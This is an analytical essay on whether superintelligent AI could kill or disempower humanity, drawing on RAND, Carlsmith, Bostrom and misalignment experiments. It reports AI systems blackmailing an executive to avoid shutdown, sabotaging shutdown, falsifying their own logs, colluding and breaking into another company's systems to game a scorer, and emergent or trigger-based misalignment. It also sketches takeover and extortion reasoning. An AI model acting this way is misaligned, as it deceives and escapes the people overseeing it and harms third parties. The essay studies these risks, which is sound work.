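AI also does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce that figure, and people still supervised the work. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. The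 spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't show how much the agents speed up research.

Independent tests have produced less favourable results. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since, but the results suggest that AI can carry out experiments more easily than it can produce research that specialists trust.

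Nearly all these measurements concern work on computers. An AI that can break into a power company's network may be able to shut down its power stations, but it would need people or very capable robots to repair them.

### Killing very many people and killing everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Michael Vermeer and colleagues, examines what an AI would have to do to cause human extinction by three possible routes: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the atmosphere. It draws on existing research and specialists' knowledge of each route. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI, but the team set its scepticism aside for the analysis.

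Vermeer and colleagues thought nuclear weapons were unlikely to kill everyone. The world has about 12,000 warheads, and people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a global famine, but they concluded that a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. They still took seriously the possibility of an AI starting a nuclear war by deceiving officials or gaining control of the weapons.

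A pathogen is a greater threat because it spreads by itself. Vermeer and colleagues found it plausible that people could one day attack with a new pathogen. Even if the pathogen infected all 8 billion people and killed 99.99% of them, 800,000 would survive. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to find those survivors, and they thought it would need large numbers of capable robots to do so.

The third route relies on industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. With enough of them, an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable, but it would have to keep factories producing huge quantities while people tried to stop it. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team considered extinction through either climate change or nuclear war unlikely. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team also found that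 AI could cause considerable devastation if it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on many possible causes, finds that extinction may seem unlikely but can't be ruled out.

Isolated survivors make extinction much harder to cause than mass killing. Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 separate groups of people, and each has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. But their fates may not be independent. A poisoned atmosphere would affect every group, and an intelligent enemy could keep looking for the ones it had missed.

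The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The group objects that nobody can know whether a superintelligence would choose one of RAND's three routes. It also argues that an AI could take control without killing many people, and then bring about extinction slowly by any method. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the Dutch population, and after which the Netherlands surrendered. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people.

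The objection about unknown routes is fair, but it can't show that any particular route would work. As one reader commented below the reply, a concrete example would have made it stronger. The argument about control is much better, because conquerors rarely need to kill most of the people they want to rule. But Rotterdam is a misleading precedent, because the German army had already invaded and had soldiers and officials to run the country afterwards. An AI would need robots or obedient people to do the same. It might hire, deceive or threaten people, as the Observatory suggests, but each of them could refuse or raise the alarm.

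Even an AI that controlled the world would endanger itself by killing everyone. Today's data centres depend on people who repair power lines, mine metals and make replacement parts, so an AI that killed them all would soon stop running. That protection would disappear once robots could do this work without human help, and an AI already in control could wait until then.

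## Why would a superintelligence harm people?

An AI able to subdue or kill everyone would still need a reason to do so. The main argument for the danger is that a superintelligence indifferent to people would harm them as a side effect of, or a means to, some other goal. Similarly, people who build a dam for electricity drown the animals in the valley without hating them. A machine that sought harm for its own sake would need a separate explanation.

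The danger comes from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour reliably brings closer, so a chess program has the goal of winning whether or not it feels anything.

### Can a very intelligent machine have a foolish goal?

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at finding ways to reach a goal, so a superintelligence could devote itself to calculating the digits of pi.

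Some philosophers think that a superintelligence would see that its goal was worthless and that harming people was wrong. If there are moral truths, and anyone who understands them is moved to act on them, greater intelligence should bring better morals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) responds with the example of a program trained to lose at chess, which doesn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, as it becomes more intelligent. He adds that intelligent humans have committed many atrocities.

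The chess example is not decisive, because a superintelligence would understand ethics, whereas a chess program does not. According to *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replies that an AI could have final goals so strong and stable that nothing it learned would override them. This shows at most that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals could exist. As Carlsmith acknowledges, intelligence and good goals might still usually go together in practice.

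Nobody has shown that a machine that understands morality will also care about it. Today's chatbots offer some hope that a superintelligence would, since they learned from human writing and answer many ethical questions sensibly. But a successful swindler also knows what other people consider wrong, so sensible answers aren't enough to show that a machine cares about morality.

### Why many goals make power useful

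In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. Unless its designers took precautions, it would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off, and would try to obtain more computing power. Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

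Nick Bostrom's examples of goals that help achieve many other goals, listed in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023), are survival, better reasoning, better technology, more resources and keeping one's present goals. The last is the least obvious. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would probably calculate fewer if somebody gave it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This could make a mistake in its goals very hard to correct.

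People would be in such a machine's way because they could switch it off or alter it, and because they use land and energy. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where radioactive contamination is hard to remove but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the thesis. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal favours, staying on is the better choice in 90% of cases. With 99 other outcomes, the figure rises to 99%.

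But developers don't pick goals at random, and a machine whose goal was to stop when told would accept shutdown. Hadshar cites later proofs that extend the result to agents that choose imperfectly and to some that learn their goals in training. She considers the theoretical case relatively strong for sufficiently capable AI that pursues goals consistently, but it is uncertain how far future systems will do that.

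In a 2019 article, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals. Machines have no such history, so they would seek power only if somebody built that drive into them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. It only has to work out that it can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off.

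LeCun's better argument is that designers could add rules that take priority over the task, such as never resisting shutdown. This would work if they could put such a rule directly into the machine. LeCun wants to develop AI with a different design that would allow this, but the training methods behind today's leading systems do not.

### What training leaves uncertain

Developers train a modern AI system by letting it produce answers or actions, scoring the results, and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They do not write goals into the system. This approach can go wrong even if the training works as intended.

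One cause is a score that doesn't match what the developers want. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal instruction but defeats its purpose. OpenAI once trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Hadshar also describes a case that harmed people, in which an American healthcare system used predicted spending to measure how ill patients were. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients.

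A system may learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, a program learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the program still went to the corner.

Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming. The evidence of goal misgeneralisation was much weaker, and all of it came from demonstrations that involved no real harm. She also points out that observers can't be sure from a system's behaviour that it has learned a goal. The program in the maze may simply have learned to turn right and up. In one study she cites, more capable systems departed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly, which might make the problem hard to anticipate.

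Training can favour the wrong goal. Suppose a developer trains a system on 1,000 tasks, 20 of which are impossible but can be passed by cheating. A system that tries to do the work honestly passes 980, while one that tries to get a high score by any means passes all 1,000. The developer can't tell the two apart on the 980 possible tasks, because they behave identically, and on the other 20 training rewards the system that cheats.

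Learning the same behaviour can also affect a model differently depending on what it is told about that behaviour. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that had read descriptions of ways to cheat and then learned to use them on programming tasks. In 12% of trials, it also sabotaged code meant for safety research, though nobody had trained it to do that. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This is encouraging because a simple change helped a great deal, but it also shows how little a developer can infer from the behaviour alone.

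### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned these ideas into an argument with six premises about the world by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Other people later did the same, and comparing their probabilities shows where they disagree. The table includes estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project; Thorstad, the critic of the singularity hypothesis; and a group of superforecasters, whose answers the company Good Judgment combined in 2023.

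| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 77% | 80% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% | 75% | 58% | 0.1% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% | 30% |
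| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
| **Overall estimate** | **5%** | **65%** | **1%** | **0.00002%** |

Carlsmith's total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

He called his numbers unstable, and found that low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. If the first two premises were certain, his original figures for the other four would give about 10%. That last figure matters because companies already have strong incentives to build AI agents, which can plan and carry out long tasks.

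The overall estimates don't always equal the product of the six figures. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but catastrophe could also happen if one of the premises were false. The superforecasters' figures multiply to only 0.2%, but each figure combines many people's answers, and the product of combined answers need not equal the combined overall estimate.

On the superforecasters' figures, there is a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's. If those three are true, the chance that the remaining three are also true is only 0.5% on the superforecasters' figures, compared with 25% on Carlsmith's. The superforecasters thought dangerous machines were quite likely, but expected people to contain them.

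Carlsmith also expects people to respond to accidents. He notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and far less severe than humanity losing power forever. After a serious incident, companies might withdraw products and governments might pass laws or ban some systems. He doubts that these responses would be enough if AI improved very quickly, if safer systems were less profitable, or if misaligned systems behaved well until resistance was hopeless. Thorstad's estimate is tiny mainly because of the third and fifth premises. He finds little positive argument that AI will seek power, and he doubts that people would lose theirs permanently.

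In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung uses similar premises about capability, incentives and the difficulty of building safe AI to reach a much more confident conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are nearly certain of disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so the systems' goals will be only loosely related to their training. Evolution favoured human ancestors who liked energy-rich food, yet their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might similarly pursue a strange goal that doesn't require any living people.

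They also think that developers will get only one chance. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Any method for controlling a superintelligence would have to work the first time, even though developers could have tested it only on weaker machines.

This is a good reason not to rely on trial and error, but it doesn't justify near certainty. Developers can inspect and retrain their machines, though imperfectly, which was not possible in evolution. Machines may also improve gradually enough for some lessons from weaker ones to apply to stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares are right only if nearly every attempt to control the machines fails, and the evidence so far is too mixed to show that.

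### Tests for deception and power-seeking

Researchers have tested many models by giving them a goal and an opportunity to misbehave. In June 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where they could read and send emails. In one version, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

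The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and said they had seen no such blackmail in real use. Claude used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The result is still a concern despite the artificial setting, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

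Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs to continue working on a set of mathematics problems. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of the task, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that confusion about the instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive. This is reassuring about present systems, but Omohundro's argument doesn't assume a drive to survive, only a task that shutdown would interrupt.

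Training can reduce such behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that a new kind of training cut o3's rate of covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also showed more awareness of being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

By early 2026 developers were also finding problems in their own systems. *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an unofficial AI-written summary of a METR report, lists 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both deception and a system exceeding its authority. It adds that no company found clear evidence of AI seeking long-term power in ordinary use. An AI-written summary is not a reliable source for exact figures, but the same pattern of frequent cheating without a visible long-term plan appeared in a much larger incident that summer.

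### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. After six days of work at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

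OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they worked together to get a passing score anyway.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked another company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents could already produce correct answers, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. The assumption that led to the attack was apparently wrong, since, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI does not seem to have included any such check.

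The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the others. Agents joined the attack despite noting in their reasoning that it went beyond their assigned tasks. One agent refused after judging the attack malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the Less Wrong post about the investigation.

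The incident supports the main argument because none of the agents needed to hate Hugging Face. Ordinary pressure to complete a task was enough to produce unauthorised access, concealment and large-scale cooperation. The incident also weakens the view that understanding morality makes machines behave well, since agents could recognise that they were exceeding their task and still carry on.

But the agents seemed to be aiming only for a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues found no plan to control people or gain power for its own sake. Breaking into a company's computers is also much easier than permanently defeating humanity. A future system with a longer-lasting goal might use similar methods to do something far worse, but the incident can't show how likely developers are to create one.

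Wijk and colleagues also had limited information. They had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents, and their data was missing some of the communication. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR now wants deeper investigations into whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

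In 2023 Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. The Hugging Face attack is arguably one, on a small scale, because the agents pursued an unintended goal by gaining access they weren't meant to have. Her overall description of the evidence as "concerning but inconclusive" still fits the extreme form of power-seeking that would threaten humanity. The evidence has become more concerning since then, but there is still no example of an AI trying to take control of a society.

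The incident could strengthen or weaken Carlsmith's argument. It makes misaligned behaviour in capable systems look more likely, but as a warning it might also lead people to prevent something worse. Warnings help only if people notice them in time, however, and OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until the attack was over.

### From seeking power to taking over

Even a machine that seeks power might not try to take over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales examines what would have to be true for people to lose power as AI gains it. AI can gain power without people losing it. For example, an AI that earns money by curing diseases gains resources while its patients also benefit. A machine might also seek only a little power, or other machines might stop it from getting more.

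A takeover attempt would also be a gamble. Suppose total control is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and cooperating with people is worth 0.3. The AI does better to attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30%. If cooperating were worth 0.99, because the AI's goal needs few resources, the chance would have to be above 99%.

This is a good reply to the claim that instrumental convergence alone proves AI will take over. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because a takeover's chance of success rises with the AI's ability. An AI that could succeed 99.9% of the time would have a reason to act in both cases, unless it cared about people or had some other reason to hold back. People would therefore be safest if cooperation gave machines most of what they wanted and takeover remained difficult.

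### Could people and machines keep a bargain?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that people and AI systems might fight even if cooperation could satisfy both, for the same reasons that states go to war when a bargain would leave both sides better off. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what people will do.

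Humans and an AI might go to war because they disagree about who would win. Suppose each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over. Each side then expects to get 56% of the original total from war, on average (0.7 × 0.8), so it would reject any settlement that gave it less. No settlement can give both sides 56%. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because AI's abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

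Promises would be even harder to rely on, because AI, like a rising state, would be gaining power. People might attack early or demand an off-switch. But an AI that accepted an off-switch would have to trust people never to use it unfairly, and would then have little power to enforce the deal. Goldstein thinks an AI's wish to improve itself would raise the same problem, since even a limited right to do so would shift the balance of power.

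Once fighting began, it might be hard to limit. States can agree to spare civilians or stay behind a border because both sides have civilians and territory, but AI systems may have neither. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side then does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% confident that the other will too.

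Goldstein's argument assumes, but doesn't show, that the goals of AI systems will conflict with people's. It also requires the systems to act together, though the Hugging Face attack suggests that large numbers of agents can organise themselves within days when they share a goal. Goldstein excludes machines far stronger than humanity, which would have no need to bargain with people. The danger he describes therefore applies mostly to the period before superintelligence, when people and machines could still seriously hurt each other.

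To make war less likely, he suggests measuring AI's abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems a place in democratic politics or even some territory. A limit on AI's abilities would be easiest to impose before any system was strong enough to resist it. Granting political rights or territory is more dangerous because, although a misaligned system would then have more to lose from a war, it would also have more power to win one.

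## Could a superintelligence be malevolent?

A malevolent superintelligence would seek to harm people as an end in itself. It might hunt down the last survivors even if they posed no threat, or keep them alive in order to hurt them, whereas an indifferent machine would have no further reason to hurt people once they were out of its way. People and AI systems might also fight without either side wanting the other to suffer, because neither could trust the other to keep a bargain.

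Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including a cruel one. But the thesis doesn't explain where a cruel goal would come from.

### Building one deliberately

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) noted in *Unethical Research* that they knew of no papers on how somebody might make AI malevolent, although researchers had written hundreds on making it safe. They followed the custom in computer security, where experts publish attacks so that others can build defences, but left out design details that would help an attacker.

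Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven kinds of groups that might want a malevolent AI, most of which want something other than harm. Armies and governments want dominance, companies want a monopoly, and criminals want to avoid taking risks themselves. Only doomsday cults clearly want mass destruction for its own sake. They also use "malevolent" loosely, to include machines that become dangerous through a design mistake, so part of their paper is about misalignment rather than malice.

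They think secrecy and a lack of expert oversight would help such a group most. They therefore distrust software that outsiders can't inspect, but admit that publishing the code is also dangerous, because people with little skill could turn a safe system into a harmful one. Anyone can now download and retrain capable AI models, so both dangers are real.

Some people will certainly try to make a superintelligence malevolent. In April 2023, within a month of GPT-4's release, an anonymous user gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful nuclear weapons and posted hostile messages on Twitter, but achieved nothing. In March 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse, and the company took it offline after 16 hours, as *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recounts. These were pranks or stunts, but the Japanese cult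 Aum Shinrikyo was serious about mass killing. It recruited scientists, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, harming no one because it had used a strain meant for vaccines. In 1995 it killed 13 people with nerve gas on the city's underground.

People who want mass destruction have so far been rare and not very competent, and a superintelligence would be much harder to make than nerve gas. They would also struggle to give it a cruel goal, because nobody knows how to reliably give such a machine any chosen goal.

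Solving this problem would also help a small group that wanted a malevolent superintelligence. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* cites work by Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield, who showed in 2016 that they could easily modify a robot designed to behave ethically so that it behaved competitively or even aggressively. A robot that can predict what will help a person can also predict what will hurt them. The most likely way for a small group to get a malevolent superintelligence may therefore be to steal a benevolent one and retrain it.

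### Cruel people with obedient machines

An obedient superintelligence would serve a tyrant just as well as a malevolent one. Althaus and Baumann examine what cruel people might do with advanced technology in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They describe such people by four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others to gain power or wealth), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao had these traits, and that people like them may be overrepresented among leaders because they are so keen to gain power.

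Death has so far limited how long any dictator could rule. Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Stalin with an AGI that did what he wanted and a copy of his mind that could live indefinitely. His rule might never end, and nobody would be left to restrain him.

They admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to wider dangers is fairly weak. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in rulers who did great harm, and political instability or ideology may explain atrocities better than personality does. Psychologists also learn about psychopaths mainly from prisoners, who may be quite unlike those clever enough to avoid prison. Still, if one person controlled an AI that could replace an army and a civil service, that person's character would matter far more than a ruler's does today.

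*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a later essay by Althaus and others, puts more weight on ideology. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics. It concludes that the worst futures may come from AI that does exactly what a fanatic intends, rather than from misaligned AI.

The essay includes a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% of respondents gave all three of the following answers: they agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever; they chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain; and they said that at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19% to 25%. If the six samples were equal in size, each had about 180 people, so a result of 12% represents about 22 people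 and has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Endorsing hell in a questionnaire also has no consequences for the respondent. But even if only a tenth of these respondents meant it, that would be about one person in a hundred, and a ruler with a superintelligence could act on such a wish.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a small group seize power. Coups have always required many helpers, who can refuse, as Soviet soldiers did in 1991. AI systems could replace these helpers if developers made them loyal to one leader instead of to the law. A developer might also build in a secret loyalty, or a few people might keep exclusive access to the systems best at hacking and strategy. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access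 to the most powerful systems.

A commenter on the Less Wrong version of the essay *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who used AI to stage a coup might not keep their power. They would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup, with few people left to supervise those systems, so a misaligned one could easily take power for itself.

In all these cases, the cruelty is the ruler's and not the machine's. If the ruler decided to stop hurting people, an obedient machine would stop too, whereas a malevolent one would carry on. Better methods of making AI obedient would help prevent a malevolent machine, but they would make a tyrant more powerful, so protection against tyrants has to come from courts, elections and rules about who controls AI. A machine would be malevolent in the full sense, however, if a dying tyrant trained it to share his hatreds and left it in charge.

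### A reward with the wrong sign

A programming error once trained a language model to write what people didn't want. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue text in ways that human raters preferred. During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever the raters would like least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

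Most training mistakes are less extreme. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that, in the same project, models that were supposed to summarise articles learned to copy whole sentences because the raters preferred those. A mistake like that gives a system a goal somewhat different from the intended one. A sign error makes the system pursue the opposite of what it has been told people value, so the more accurate that description is, the worse the result. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, has argued for a similar reason that a slightly misaligned AI could cause more suffering than one whose goals had nothing to do with people.

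*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum post, describes how OpenAI's accident cast doubt on an earlier belief that outcomes worse than death would take a kind of negative miracle. The accident shows that such bugs happen, but anyone who read a page of the model's output would have noticed this one. To cause a catastrophe, a sign error would have to stay hidden through months of testing, or slip into a late update of a machine already too powerful to correct. Modern developers also train their systems with many different signals, so reversing one would probably produce a confused system rather than a perfectly evil one.

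### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce hostile behaviour without any bug. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe an effect that surprised researchers in the field when they first reported it in February 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they had expected. But it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

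Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Over a set of eight questions, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none before the extra training. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. To find the cause, they varied the training material:

| What GPT-4o learned from | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with unexplained security flaws | 20% |
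| Code without such flaws | No similar effect |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar effect |
| The same flawed code, after users had asked for it | No similar effect |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Yes, mostly when the questions resembled the training material |
| Number sequences from an ordinary model | None or almost none |

The fourth row is the most informative because the code was identical but the user had requested the flaws, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model's behaviour depends on the intention the examples imply. Somebody who secretly adds flaws to a stranger's program is malicious, and the model seems to have learned to behave like such a person in general. This agrees with the Anthropic experiment in which telling a model that cheating was acceptable removed most of its wider misbehaviour.

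Researchers at OpenAI later identified a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that grew stronger when a model was trained on insecure code. The pattern then appeared when the model answered questions unrelated to programming. Other teams have reduced the misbehaviour by subtracting similar patterns from models' internal activity.

According to Betley and colleagues, misalignment appeared only if at least 75% of the training examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced it, even when those examples came from another subject. The problem therefore seems fairly easy to correct once developers know about it, but it may be harder to prevent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found none that clearly reduced broad misalignment while teaching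 the narrow task equally well. They also found that a model's internal activity before the extra training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly, which might give developers a warning.

### Does a hostile answer reveal a hostile goal?

A model can write that humans should be slaves without trying to enslave anyone. It has a goal only if its behaviour reliably brings some outcome closer, and even after the extra training, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers, and one of the eight questions asked what the model would do as ruler of the world, which is close to asking it to role-play a villain.

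The models trained on insecure code also usually still refused openly harmful requests. We would expect a machine that wanted people to suffer to help a user who wanted the same thing. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and they warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

A plan to hurt people would also take many consistent steps. If a model acted maliciously one time in five, and each step were independent of the others, it would take ten malicious steps in a row only about once in ten million attempts:

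0.2^10 ≈ 0.0000001.

But the steps would not be independent. Language models tend to continue in the style of what they have already written, so one that had started to act like a villain might well go on doing so. If it also controlled a computer or a bank account, it could harm people whether it had a real goal or was only playing a part.

In the most worrying result, Betley and colleagues produced models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger word appeared in the request, so ordinary tests could have missed the problem. These experiments show that developers can create a malicious character by accident and might not notice. There is still no evidence that such a character has lasting aims of its own.

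### Threats between AI systems

A machine that cares nothing about people might hurt them deliberately to put pressure on a machine that does care. Imagine that an extortionist AI threatens to torture people unless their protector, another AI, hands over resources. The extortionist gains 10 if the protector gives in. If the protector refuses, carrying out the threat costs the extortionist 1. With a probability q that the protector gives in, making the threat is worth

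10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1,

which is positive whenever q is above one eleventh. So the threat is worth making even if the protector refuses nine times out of ten, and in those nine cases people are tortured for nothing. The extortionist might still carry out its threats because it wanted other machines to believe it in future, or because it had committed itself in advance so that the protector would take it seriously.

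An AI that used suffering to extort people wouldn't be malevolent by a strict definition, because the suffering would be a means to an end. But it would choose whatever people could bear least, which a machine that harmed them as a side effect would have no reason to do. Such tactics might also become goals in themselves. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism presumably evolved because they were useful to some humans in some circumstances. Training AI systems by making them compete might favour similar traits, and Althaus and Baumann want training to reward cooperation instead.

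The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London that published their essay, studies how to keep AI systems out of such conflicts. One of Baumann's proposals is to give an AI a surrogate goal. Developers would make the AI care about something worthless, such as a certain kind of metal sphere, and respond to threats against it exactly as it would to threats against people. An extortionist could then threaten the spheres instead of people, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat. The idea is ingenious, but it would work only if the extortionist believed that the AI really cared about the spheres.

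In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on the forum Less Wrong that a future superintelligence might torture copies of everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it, because people who expected this punishment would help. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the idea famous as Roko's basilisk. The argument fails because punishing people after the machine exists would use up resources and could not make anyone in the past build it sooner. The threat could work only on people who were willing to give in and could predict the machine's decisions in detail, which nobody today can do. Ignoring such threats also removes the reason for making them. People can just as easily imagine a machine that punishes those who did help, so the possibility of punishment is no reason either to help or to refuse.

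### Why some researchers rank suffering apart from extinction

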